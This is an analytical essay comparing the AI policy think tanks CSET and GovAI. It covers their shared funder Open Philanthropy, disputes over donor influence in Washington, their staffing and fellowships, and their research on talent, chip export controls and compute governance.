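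AI research was the last item on Dafoe's list of areas where AI might become superhuman. Automating it sounded exotic in 2018, but by 2025 CSET was holding a workshop on the subject. Dafoe also suggested that rivals would be more likely to cooperate once both saw an existential danger. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on superintelligence, which gives his suggestion limited support.

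Dafoe was less accurate about the order of events. The AI systems of 2018 were narrow and failed simple tests of common sense, and he expected AI that could advise ordinary citizens on politics to come relatively late. Chatbots were giving such advice within about five years. He also described relations between China and the West as fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races, a claim that was already becoming doubtful when he made it.

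A national-security analyst could also have made most of the successful predictions. These predictions support Dafoe's account of the pressures on governments and companies, but not his fear that those pressures will end in catastrophe. The survey he relied on is also inconclusive. In 2016, researchers gave a 10% chance that AI would be better than people at every task within a decade. The decade is over and this has not happened, but that is consistent with a 10% forecast.

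## One funder behind both: how different were the founding aims?

Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and GovAI from the same program, although their origins look different. A former intelligence official set up CSET close to the agencies he had worked for, and a political scientist built up GovAI inside a philosopher's research institute. Open Philanthropy's published reasons for funding CSET have more to do with accidents and arms races than with beating China.

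### Why Open Philanthropy paid for CSET

Open Philanthropy filed the $55 million grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", the focus area that also covered its first gifts to Dafoe. Its staff expected AI to be good for society overall, but they saw risks from both unintended consequences and deliberate misuse. They also expected governments to face growing demands for action on AI, and thought the results would depend on details that were hard to foresee. They wanted officials to have good advice when those demands came, and named no policy for CSET to promote in their case for the grant.

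Open Philanthropy's staff shared Danzig's doubts about pursuing technological superiority and had been funding efforts to spread those doubts. According to *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy made grants for Danzig's work at CNAS in 2017 and 2018. It also paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*.

Matheny appealed to the staff because he seemed to share their concerns and people in Washington would listen to him. Leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking vouched for him in background conversations. The staff called him "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and believed he broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost. That interest is close to a definition of effective altruism, though the staff did not call him an effective altruist. Matheny had worked in global health for years and had co-founded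 New Harvest, a nonprofit.

They also published their doubts. They thought it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice, because the risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood. CSET might even cause harm if the attention it drew to AI and security led governments to regulate too soon. It also relied on Matheny and, like any new organization, was likely to meet problems that nobody had predicted. The staff went ahead because they practiced "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

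Some arithmetic from Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant and later explained the funder's approach to AI governance, helps explain the worry about premature regulation. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20, even though it is still twice as likely to help as to harm. Muehlhauser thought AI governance was full of such cases. For example, tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or they might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

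Muehlhauser also gave a historical example of what such giving could achieve. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and other specialists wrote a report on the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The foundations tried to prevent a catastrophe by paying security experts to advise officials, so the project could be described as either national-security or catastrophic-risk work.

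### The people in common

Toner had helped run the program that later paid for CSET. In May 2017 Toner was the grant investigator for a $1.5 million gift to UCLA's law school, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. The money was for research and fellowships on the governance of advanced AI. Toner then went to Beijing and was affiliated with GovAI before joining CSET as Director of Strategy and Plans.

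A footnote in Dafoe's agenda shows how small this circle was. In this version, dated August 2018, about five months before the CSET grant, Dafoe thanks nearly forty people, including Toner and Danzig. He gives special thanks to about a dozen, including Muehlhauser, Remco Zwetsloot and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot wrote with Dafoe on AI risk, worked at CSET and later co-founded a fellowship program in Washington. Commenting on a draft does not imply agreement with it, but CSET's founders and their funder clearly knew GovAI's thinking well.

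GovAI's ideas were closer to the funder's than CSET's were. Dafoe took his standard for how much AI might matter from Karnofsky, who had written of a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser used almost the same standard to choose grants. He called AI on that scale "transformative AI", and he thought relatively few people in AI governance shared his focus on it. CSET's launch goals don't mention AI on that scale.

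### Three readings of the grant

A suspicious reader might conclude that CSET was a catastrophic-risk project described in security language, and that its leaders cared mainly about an AI catastrophe but talked about China and defense because officials would listen. If so, CSET should have hired people who shared that worry, and whenever its researchers chose their own subjects, they should have returned to accidents and loss of control (AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and cannot easily be stopped).

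CSET may also have been an ordinary security institution that Open Philanthropy funded for its own reasons. In that case, most of the staff would be security specialists with no strong views on superintelligence, they would take many questions from officials, and a lot of their work would have little to do with catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy may instead have wanted GovAI to work out what should happen and CSET to advise the people who could make it happen. If so, one would expect ideas and people to move from GovAI to CSET.

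Muehlhauser's account, written shortly before President Biden took office, best fits the division of labor. He lists GovAI under research, especially on which goals are worth pursuing, and under building up the field. He lists CSET under training and advice for governments and companies on subjects such as great-power technology competition. This division makes sense for a funder that often could not tell whether a policy would help or hurt. It could pay researchers to find out, and meanwhile pay for advisers whom officials would trust whatever the researchers found.

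But Muehlhauser wrote this nearly two years after the first CSET grant, and he was sorting his own grants. He describes no agreement between GovAI and CSET, so the division may have existed mainly in the funder's thinking. He also says Open Philanthropy would support useful work "regardless of whether a given grantee has any interest in transformative AI". Someone who read only that sentence would expect CSET to be an ordinary security institution.

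CSET's own documents also fit that description. Its research agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from subjects its staff choose, according to CSET's *Funding Policy*. By Toner's account, most of the team did not expect human-level AI soon, which is also consistent with that description. As director of a center under attack for its donors, Toner had some reason to say this, but the hiring record supports it. CSET was more than six years old before it began recruiting someone for frontier AI, and a center secretly founded to work on catastrophic risk would probably have filled that job first.

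Open Philanthropy explained on its website why it funded CSET, and CSET's staff reviewed the text before publication, so the motives were hardly hidden. Still, an official who read only CSET's reports might not have known why Open Philanthropy funded it.

The renewals in 2021 are weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy made one grant in January and a larger one in August, after Matheny had left. Both were mainly for work on security and AI, and Open Philanthropy again filed them under AI risk. Murdick, by then the director, told Georgetown's student newspaper that the first grant to CSET had been "basically a risk". The decision to fund CSET again suggests that Open Philanthropy had come to value the institution as well as its founder, but it could also mean that Open Philanthropy's staff trusted the people Matheny left behind.

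The grant proposal and the agreement with Georgetown would be stronger evidence, because they would show whether CSET promised any work on catastrophic risk. Records of how CSET chose among applicants would also help, since a project focused on that risk would have favored people who worried about it. So would knowing what happened when CSET's findings went against the funder's hopes, such as when an analysis gave officials good reason to speed up.

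It currently seems most likely that Open Philanthropy was dividing labor while most of CSET's staff were simply doing security research. Matheny and Toner could work comfortably with both groups, which is probably why the arrangement lasted.

### Did one donor network gain too much influence?

Critics care less about the motives of CSET's staff than about one donor having paid so many of the people advising Washington. Brendan Bordelon made the best-known version of this charge in an October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the program that Zwetsloot co-founded. Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Facebook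 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had also given tens of millions of dollars to researchers at CSET, RAND, CNAS and other think tanks.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that this network would draw Congress's attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Raji also feared that the network would push for government licenses to build advanced AI, which would protect the companies that could most easily get them. Two of the companies likely to benefit, OpenAI and Anthropic, had close ties to the funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board.

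The people Bordelon named mostly accepted the facts about money and denied what he drew from them:

- Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. Levine also argued that licensing would burden the richest AI companies most, because it would apply only to the most dangerous systems.
- Zwetsloot said Horizon had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Bordelon had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said that applicants needed no particular worldview.
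- Tessa Baker, for CSET, said the center had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Some of its researchers, Baker added, had stressed the harms AI causes now.
- RAND's spokesperson said its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. The spokesperson for CNAS said that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources.

Bordelon did not show that any think tank had changed a finding to please Open Philanthropy. But a funder can have a large influence without interfering, because when it gives $55 million to one group of researchers, officials will hear more from that group and less from others. The replies about independence don't address this part of the charge. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained that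 the influence was "all kind of hidden". Fuller disclosure would address his complaint, but it would not give Raji's groups any more money.

A few months later, CSET faced nearly the opposite accusation. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) blames the movement for rising economic hostility toward China. It says CSET probably directed the Biden administration's October 2022 chip export controls. "Directed" is a strong word for advising officials who had their own reasons to act. But if the charge is even partly true, it should trouble Open Philanthropy more than Bordelon's, because the funder had hoped to reduce arms-race dynamics and its largest AI policy grant may have contributed to them.

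By 2025 the loudest critics were on the political right. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money, more than $1 billion in all, to a handful of donors. As evidence of the money's effect, he cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks did not show that donors caused this gap, which could have many other explanations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which these donors do not talk about. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said it supported nonpartisan work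 to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits.

Nvidia had a direct interest in the argument because it stood to make as much as $50 billion in a year from selling AI chips to China. *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* reports that the company's lobbyists presented a Republican plan to put American buyers first as the work of AI doomers. Senator Jim Banks, who had introduced the plan, called it an "America First amendment". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow. The office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, and Horizon said that host offices decide what fellows do. Both China hawks and people who fear an AI catastrophe can want such a law, so the fellow's presence is weak evidence of Banks's motives.

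In April 2026 the same newspaper reported on CSET. While Matheny worked in the White House, he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) connects this to Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the limits. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none.

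Two facts weaken the financial side of this story. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. And Open Philanthropy first funded CSET about two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so that investment cannot explain the original grant. The newspaper conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. The documents do show that CSET's founder could bring a colleague from the center straight into the White House, which is less sinister but still important.

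The latest versions of the charge barely mention CSET. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) recounts that the Department of War had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Nolan and Forlini think opponents of regulation are trying to discredit worries about AI before Congress acts on them. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the student-run Stanford Review, alleged a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown.

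The goal these critics describe is hard to reconcile with the 2019 grant, because Open Philanthropy worried at the time that CSET might bring on regulation too soon. People there may have changed their minds as AI improved, and by 2023 some of Open Philanthropy's grantees were recommending licenses. But the founding of CSET is not early evidence of a plan to slow AI down.

### What the pair can and cannot show

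CSET and GovAI are easier to compare in one way because the same donor was important to both. If one had depended on defense contractors and the other on a philanthropist, money might explain any difference between them. The donor was still supporting GovAI in June 2025, with $2.8 million, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*.

Open Philanthropy also gave the two organizations very different amounts of money. Its grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025 come to about $13 million, roughly an eighth of what it gave CSET. It had earlier given £323,646 to Oxford for Dafoe's research. GovAI also had other early backers. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* records a $276,000 grant to Dafoe at Yale, almost as much as Open Philanthropy's first gifts. A center with $100 million can hire data scientists and translators whom a small research group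 cannot afford, whatever its founders believe about AI.

Almost everything else differed as well, including the city, the country, the host and the audience. If CSET's researchers testify before Congress more often, that may be because they live nearby rather than because of how they think about AI.

GovAI has opened a permanent office in Washington, where until recently it had no permanent staff, and hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens (GovAI, 2026). If its researchers begin to ask the questions that CSET asks, the city and the audience probably explain part of the original difference between the two organizations. The test will be imperfect because AI and American politics have also changed since 2019.

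Location is also partly a result of the founding frame. A founder who wants to advise American security officials will naturally open an office in Washington, so a comparison that controlled for location would also remove some of the effect of the frame.

Two other think tanks offer a limited comparison. CNAS existed for years before Open Philanthropy funded some of its AI work, so it shows what the funder supported at an established security think tank. Eric Schmidt backed SCSP, so it is a better guide to what people starting from national security do with a different patron.

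The overlap also makes it harder to tell whether later agreement between the two centers means that evidence about AI persuaded people with very different starting points. Some of CSET's leaders shared GovAI's worries from the beginning, and the centers had a funder and several advisers in common, so part of the agreement may have been there all along.

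## Whom they hired and trained

When Jason Matheny set up CSET, he could recruit from existing professions, because Washington has many people who have worked on defense, intelligence or China. Hardly anyone had yet made a career of governing advanced AI, so Dafoe worked mostly with young scholars, and GovAI went on to put much of its effort into training. The two staffs have since become somewhat more alike, but in 2026 the organizations still look for different things in an applicant.

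### The founding teams

Most of the founding team that Open Philanthropy described in January 2019 had worked for or advised the US government. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main specialist on Chinese science and technology at the Open Source Enterprise, the part of the CIA that works from published material. Dewey Murdick, who ran data science, had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans and operations for cyber policy at the Pentagon. Jamie Baker had spent fifteen years as a judge on the court that hears appeals from American military courts, the last four as chief judge. Tessa Baker, the director of operations, had been a consultant to several federal agencies. The exceptions were Ben Buchanan, an academic who studied cybersecurity and statecraft, and Toner, who had come from Open Philanthropy and GovAI.

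CSET grew quickly. Wiblin and Harris described it as a 30-person group in July 2019. About a year later its team page listed 57 people, not all of them full-time. The page is copied in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*, an entry in LittleSis, a public database of ties between powerful people and organizations. Two of the distinguished fellows, Sue Gordon and Stephanie O'Sullivan, had each been deputy to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the American intelligence agencies. Many of the officials who received CSET's papers must have already known some of these people.

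The less famous staff mattered at least as much to the research. Ben Murphy, who led the translation of Chinese technical documents, had spent 14 years at the CIA. Huey-Meei Chang had taught Chinese and document analysis to government staff for 12 years. Anna Puglisi had been the national counterintelligence officer for East Asia and had written a book with Hannas on Chinese industrial espionage. One of the four data scientists was an economist from the Department of Agriculture who had worked on consumer demand.

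CSET's mix of backgrounds let it take on questions that most specialists could not answer alone. A 2019 paper on keeping top AI talent in the United States had four authors: Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist; James Dunham, a data scientist; Zachary Arnold, a lawyer; and Tina Huang, who had helped a government audit office review how universities comply with export controls. GovAI also counted the paper among its affiliates' publications for the year because Zwetsloot belonged to both organizations.

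GovAI was much smaller, with five full-time researchers in 2018. Dafoe did not name the five in his annual report, but he described the work of a wider group around them. Jeffrey Ding, a Rhodes scholar fluent in Mandarin, was writing about China's AI strategy. Ben Garfinkel, who had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy, was working with Dafoe on whether larger investments in a conflict help the attacker or the defender. Matthijs Maas was applying the theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung together filled one and a half project manager positions.

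GovAI had seven core researchers in 2019 and nine in 2020, along with 21 affiliates and collaborators. The newcomers included Toby Shevlane, who studied whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it, and Carina Prunkl, who organized a course on the ethics of AI. Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager came as senior visitors in 2020, according to GovAI. They had written with Dafoe on how women's suffrage affects war between countries.

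Political science seems to have been a more common background at GovAI than philosophy, even though the group belonged to a philosopher's institute. Its researchers knew a good deal about war and deterrence, but few had worked in government. (Ding, who had spent time at the State Department and the Hong Kong Legislative Council, was an exception.)

### People who belonged to both

Several people besides Zwetsloot had ties to both CSET and GovAI. Carrick Flynn, a CSET research fellow, had been GovAI's founding assistant director. Ding held a non-resident fellowship at CSET while he led GovAI's work on China. Roxanne Heston had helped with research for GovAI, Danzig and Buchanan before becoming a CSET analyst. At least one person, Ashwin Acharya, went the other way, from a visiting researcher position at CSET to a research post at Oxford.

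Including Toner, at least five people on CSET's early lists had GovAI connections. That was enough for the two organizations to exchange ideas easily, but most of CSET's staff came from elsewhere, so the rosters give little support to the suspicion that CSET was secretly a catastrophic-risk project.

Toner discussed CSET's job openings on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group that grew out of effective altruism, and Wiblin told listeners that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours. The group still includes CSET on its job board, among places it considers "particularly promising for helping AGI go well". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) CSET's applicants therefore probably included more people worried about AI than those of an ordinary security institute. But advertising to 80,000 Hours' audience doesn't mean CSET preferred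 to hire from it, and Hannas and Baker could have found work in Washington without the podcast.

### Job requirements

An organization's founding concern affects its hiring partly through the tasks it advertises. CSET's *Research Fellow- AI Applications*, an older job notice, began with the American national security community's need to turn new technology into usable capabilities quickly. The fellow would help by separating real trends from "technological hope and hype".

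In 2020, GovAI's host, the Future of Humanity Institute, advertised posts that offered freedom to think about the most important issues of the era. It welcomed candidates at every grade from a broad set of disciplines. A political scientist with a new theory of arms races would have found this advertisement more attractive than CSET's, but someone who had bought software for the Navy might have found the work too open-ended.

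The 2026 advertisements are more alike in style but still describe different jobs. In September CSET advertised for someone to lead its research on military and other security uses of AI. According to CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, this person must be comfortable judging AI against "real operational requirements" and working out how it would fit into a mission. For example, a program that plans supply routes well in a demonstration may be useless to a unit without a reliable connection. People who have served in such a unit, or bought equipment for one, are likely to think of this sooner than people who have only read about AI. The lead must also manage researchers, brief policymakers and help raise money.

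GovAI wants research fellows who can produce "impactful research" and have "a strong commitment to positively shaping the lasting impacts of AI". In an earlier notice, *Research Fellows*, it similarly sought candidates who "care deeply about the lasting impacts of AI". Motivation is therefore a formal criterion. Applicants don't have to believe in superintelligence, since someone could care about AI's lasting effects on jobs or privacy, but people who expect AI to have only modest effects probably won't apply.

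CSET also wants its research analysts to share its "mission, values and culture", but that mission is to give policymakers good analysis, which a skeptic about AI can do well. Applicants for the analyst jobs it advertised in the summer of 2026 needed a bachelor's degree, at least two years' experience in research and policy analysis, and some familiarity with a statistical program, even if they had spent years thinking about AI catastrophe.

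### Citizenship and clearances

These analysts need only the right to work in the United States without sponsorship, not American citizenship, so permanent residents can apply. CSET also does not require a security clearance, the government's permission to see secret material. It publishes its research openly, and analysts can do most of it without secret documents.

But a clearance matters later, if the analyst wants one of the government jobs that CSET hopes to prepare people for. The government normally gives clearances only to citizens, and it looks closely at their foreign contacts. This is a particular problem for China specialists, who make friends abroad during the years they spend there learning the language. Toner and Wiblin discussed in 2019 whether someone could become a China expert and still get a clearance. Studying abroad does not rule out a clearance. According to their LittleSis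 biographies, Hannas and Murphy both studied in Taiwan, Murphy also studied in mainland China, and both worked for the CIA.

GovAI hires more internationally, and it lists visas among its ordinary staff costs. The difference partly reflects the groups' founding purposes, because a group that wants to advise several governments gains from having staff of several nationalities. Some of it may also be bureaucratic, since Georgetown treats the analyst jobs as ineligible for the usual visa for specialized workers, a rule that might apply equally to research centers in unrelated fields.

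### GovAI's fellowship

GovAI could not hire many experienced specialists in governing advanced AI, so it started to train new ones. Its three-month fellowship began in 2019 with five people. Fellows do a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet others in the field. The fellowship fits Dafoe's guess that most of the value of such research comes from something other than its published answers.

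The program stayed small for several years, and then applications rose enormously:

| Program and year | Applications | Fellows | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2019 | over 250 | 5 | under 2% |
| GovAI, 2020 | about 140 | 7 | about 5% |
| GovAI, 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% |
| GovAI, 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.4% |
| GovAI, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.5% |
| IAPS, 2025 | over 5,600 | 29 | 0.5% |

The numbers of 2020 applications and 2023 fellows are estimates based on percentages GovAI published. The shares are also rough, because people may apply in one year for a place in the next.

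GovAI almost certainly had 81 fellows in 2025, the figure in the main text of its annual report, although Garfinkel's introduction gives 74. GovAI describes the increase from 36 fellows in 2024 as 125%, which gives exactly 81. It also describes the planned growth to around 100 in 2026 as "nearly 25%", whereas growth from 74 would be 35%.

About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the program. Most of the others are in graduate school, in temporary jobs or in other fields, including technical AI safety. This is a good result for three months' training, but GovAI now chooses fewer than one applicant in 200, and many of those it chooses would surely have found such jobs anyway. In a survey reported in GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the average former fellow estimated that the program had advanced their career by a year and increased their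 impact by 50%. Following the applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test, because people are not very good at judging what would have happened otherwise.

Some of GovAI's 2025 fellows went to work for governments, while others joined think tanks or AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That year GovAI also supported 15 Research Scholars, who stay for one year and sometimes join the permanent staff.

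GovAI's full-time staff, including visitors, also grew during 2025, from around 30 to 40, and its research team grew from 11 to 17. Its spending rose from $6.07 million to $11.9 million. Researchers are now a minority of the staff, and GovAI thinks the wider field is short of managers, event organizers and communications people too. It planned a separate fellowship track for them for summer 2026.

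The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank on the catastrophic-risk side, accepted almost the same share of its applicants as GovAI did and added ten staff during the year (IAPS, 2025). The number of applications GovAI received therefore probably has more to do with the popularity of AI policy as a career than with GovAI's reputation. Both organizations also run a fellowship, as one would expect if people who worry about catastrophe had to create their own profession. Two cases cannot prove this, and a small organization might also run a fellowship because it is a cheap way to get research done.

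### How CSET trains people

CSET also set out in 2019 to prepare people for policy jobs, mostly by employing them. Several of its early analysts worked there while studying for Georgetown's master's degree in security studies. It still takes on students, and one recent student project was to sort more than 14,000 pieces of space debris by type and owner, according to its careers page. A student who does this learns to build a dataset that an official might use, but may never have to form a view on the future of AI.

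There seem to be no public figures on how many people apply to CSET or how many of its former analysts stay in the field. The 80,000 Hours job board lists CSET as having between 51 and 100 employees, so GovAI, with 40, is now at least two-fifths its size. In 2019, GovAI's core research team was less than a quarter the size of CSET's whole staff.

### Recruiting from each other's territory

In October 2025 GovAI opened its first fellowship in Washington, for people who want careers in American AI policy. It planned a larger one for the summer of 2026, and a part-time online course that autumn for congressional and executive staff. It also took on two Research Scholars to work on American policy. GovAI names eleven new scholars in its 2025 report, among them Rebecca Hersman and Tom Reed, but does not describe their earlier careers, so the report does not show how many of GovAI's recruits come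 from defense.

The evidence is clearer among senior people. Anderljung, who now directs GovAI's research, is also an adjunct fellow at CNAS. At the end of 2025, GovAI's five-member board included Toner of CSET; Ding, a former CSET fellow; and Tasha McCauley, who had held an adjunct post at RAND. So GovAI's leaders can get advice from people who know security think tanks well, although Toner and Ding were part of GovAI's circle before CSET existed.

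CSET has moved toward GovAI's subject by creating a research area on frontier AI. Its job notice, *Frontier AI Research Lead*, describes the work as an extension of the center's existing projects, especially those on cybersecurity and on grants for technical research. The lead will run a new team, and another copy of the notice lists a salary of $100,000 to $190,000. The team's analysts will study what the best models can do, how dangerous they are, and whether "superintelligence" is a realistic prospect.

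GovAI's researchers would recognize all of these questions. But CSET required the same qualifications of its frontier AI and military technology analysts, and asked neither group for a background in AI safety. It apparently expects people with ordinary research skills to be able to learn the subject.

CSET also continues to fill senior posts from the defense world. Its new lead for national security applications will report to the director of analysis. HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role* reports that CSET chose LaPointe, previously the Navy's director of strategic assessment, for the director's job. Before taking the Navy post, she co-founded the Institute for Assured Autonomy at Johns Hopkins University, which works on making autonomous systems trustworthy.

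## What they chose to study

CSET published its first papers in September 2019 and its 50th analysis a year later, according to its review of its first three years. GovAI, which was much smaller, was producing ten to fifteen pieces a year at the time. The two centers shared a funder and several people but mostly studied different things.

### The first two years

Sorted by main question, the early research divides like this:

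| Main question | CSET, 2019–2020 | GovAI, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival states' capabilities | 4 | 2 |
| Chip supply chains and export controls | 3 | 0 |
| Talent and immigration | 8 | 0 |
| Military and cyber use | 2 | 2 |
| Accidents, misuse and extreme risks | 0 | 4 |
| Conduct of companies and researchers | 0 | 2 |
| Agreements, standards and alliances | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 20 |

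The GovAI column counts once each of the reports, papers, thesis and syllabus listed in GovAI's first two annual reports. The CSET column is a sample of 24 reports and briefs, less than half of what CSET had published by November 2020. Sixteen come from its publication list for seven months of that year, and CSET or GovAI mentioned the other eight elsewhere. Both columns leave out opinion articles, testimony and translations.

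Some works could go in more than one row. CSET's *The Chipmakers*, for example, is about the people who make chips, so it is listed under talent, but it would also fit under supply chains. Moving a few titles would not change the general pattern, in which rival states, supply chains and talent make up 15 of CSET's 24 pieces and only 2 of GovAI's 20.

Talent was by far CSET's largest subject. Its researchers found that more than 90% of foreign students who complete an AI-related PhD in the United States are still there a year later, and more than 80% after five years. Tina Huang and Zachary Arnold compared American immigration rules with those of Britain, Canada, France and Australia, and thought the American rules might be driving talent away. According to CSET, Will Hunt and Remco Zwetsloot concluded in *The Chipmakers* that immigration restrictions directly conflicted with American efforts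 to secure the chip supply. CSET's focus on national security therefore led it to argue for looser immigration rules, at least for engineers.

GovAI published nothing on this subject in its first two years. If the main danger is that a developer anywhere builds a system it cannot control, the country where the developer's engineers live matters less.

CSET and GovAI each have three works on agreements, standards and alliances, but they cover different kinds of agreement. Two of CSET's are about working with allies to promote democratic values and resist authoritarian uses of AI. GovAI's researchers asked whether the world needs one central institution for AI, how international standards could spread safe practices among laboratories, and how to write an agreement that would survive the upheaval of very advanced AI. CSET's third work comes closer to these questions. It was listed in an early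 CSET newsletter as *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, with a subtitle about lessons for "pragmatic engagement".

### Who can make advanced chips?

CSET's best-known early research is on the advanced chips that AI needs. Its staff chose the subject themselves rather than taking up a question officials were already asking. They say that in 2019 there was "shockingly little research" on what chips meant for national security.

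Saif Khan, a former technology lawyer, wrote much of this research. CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), which he wrote with Alexander Mann, explains why the hardware matters. An ordinary processor has to do many kinds of work reasonably well. AI chips do the calculations AI needs much faster and more efficiently, but are worse at other things. Modern AI needs so many of these calculations that a country without such chips would find it very hard to develop or use AI on a large scale.

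*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified photolithography equipment, the machines that use light to print circuits on silicon, as a key constraint on China's chipmaking. China needed these machines to make chips with features of 45 nanometers or less, and only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. Leading manufacturers had reached 45 nanometers more than ten years earlier, so China depended on foreign machines for older kinds of chips as well as the latest.

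Khan recommended coordinated export controls because the United States could not cut off this supply alone. CSET later said Washington might also need Taiwan, South Korea, Britain and Germany as partners, depending on the product. It also wanted the government to support domestic chipmaking through subsidies, long-term research and training. CSET's aim was for China "to remain reliant" on the United States and other democracies for state-of-the-art chips.

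This argument rests on facts anyone can check, namely who sells the machines and whether Chinese firms can make their own. It is less clear what a government gains by keeping China dependent, since a country that fears losing its supply has a strong reason to build a replacement.

GovAI's first published view of export controls was skeptical. In a 2019 article, Jade Leung, Allan Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued from history that, unless governments use them carefully, such controls are a poor tool for technologies like AI that have both civilian and military uses. In its summary of the article, GovAI called them at best a "niche" tool. A CSET issue brief from early 2020 sorted controls on AI technologies into those that would work, those that would not, and those that would hurt the United States and its allies. Khan's proposal covered a machine that very few companies can build,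 which is the kind of niche where controls might work.

### Who is using the chips, and for what?

GovAI's later work on compute governance starts from the problem that regulators can't enforce a safety rule until they know who is building a dangerous system. Software and data are easy to copy and hide, but advanced chips come from a few manufacturers, and training a leading model takes thousands of them running for weeks or months. A regulator who can track the chips can therefore find most of the developers worth inspecting.

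An early version of this idea appeared in a 2020 report on how AI developers could prove their claims about safety to outsiders. The report proposed, among other things, measuring precisely how much computing power a project uses. OpenAI researchers led the work, and 9 of the 59 authors were GovAI researchers or affiliates, according to GovAI. Khan, CSET's chip specialist, was also an author, and the report came out in the same month as his *AI Chips*.

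By October 2023, Lennart Heim of GovAI and his co-author Janet Egan had proposed that companies renting out computing power check who their customers are, as banks must. The government would set a threshold high enough to leave out ordinary customers. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above it and report the high-risk ones, and the government would try to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. If a customer turned out to be doing something dangerous, the cloud company could cut off access at once, which nobody can do with a chip already sold.

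Suppose one company in California and another in Shanghai each rent 20,000 advanced chips for three months. An analyst following CSET's early argument would ask how the Shanghai company got access to the chips and whether the United States could have prevented it. An analyst starting from GovAI's question would ask what both companies are training, and might worry more about the Californian one if its model is more capable.

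The scheme has some gaps. A large company that trains its models in its own data centers has no outside provider to check on it, so it would have to report on itself. The threshold would also go out of date, since researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. And a regulator can't tell whether a model is dangerous just from knowing that a company is training a large one.

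By 2023 the two lines of research already overlapped. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, CSET's researchers studied how Chinese companies might rent the same chips through the cloud. They wrote two papers on what the government could do about this under existing law (CSET 2023). Egan and Heim also presented their scheme as a way to close this loophole. A policymaker could therefore support customer checks either to keep China from using the chips or to monitor all customers. The same is true of checking where chips are, a newer idea that CSET's *CyberAI* page lists as the subject of a September 2026 report on smuggling.

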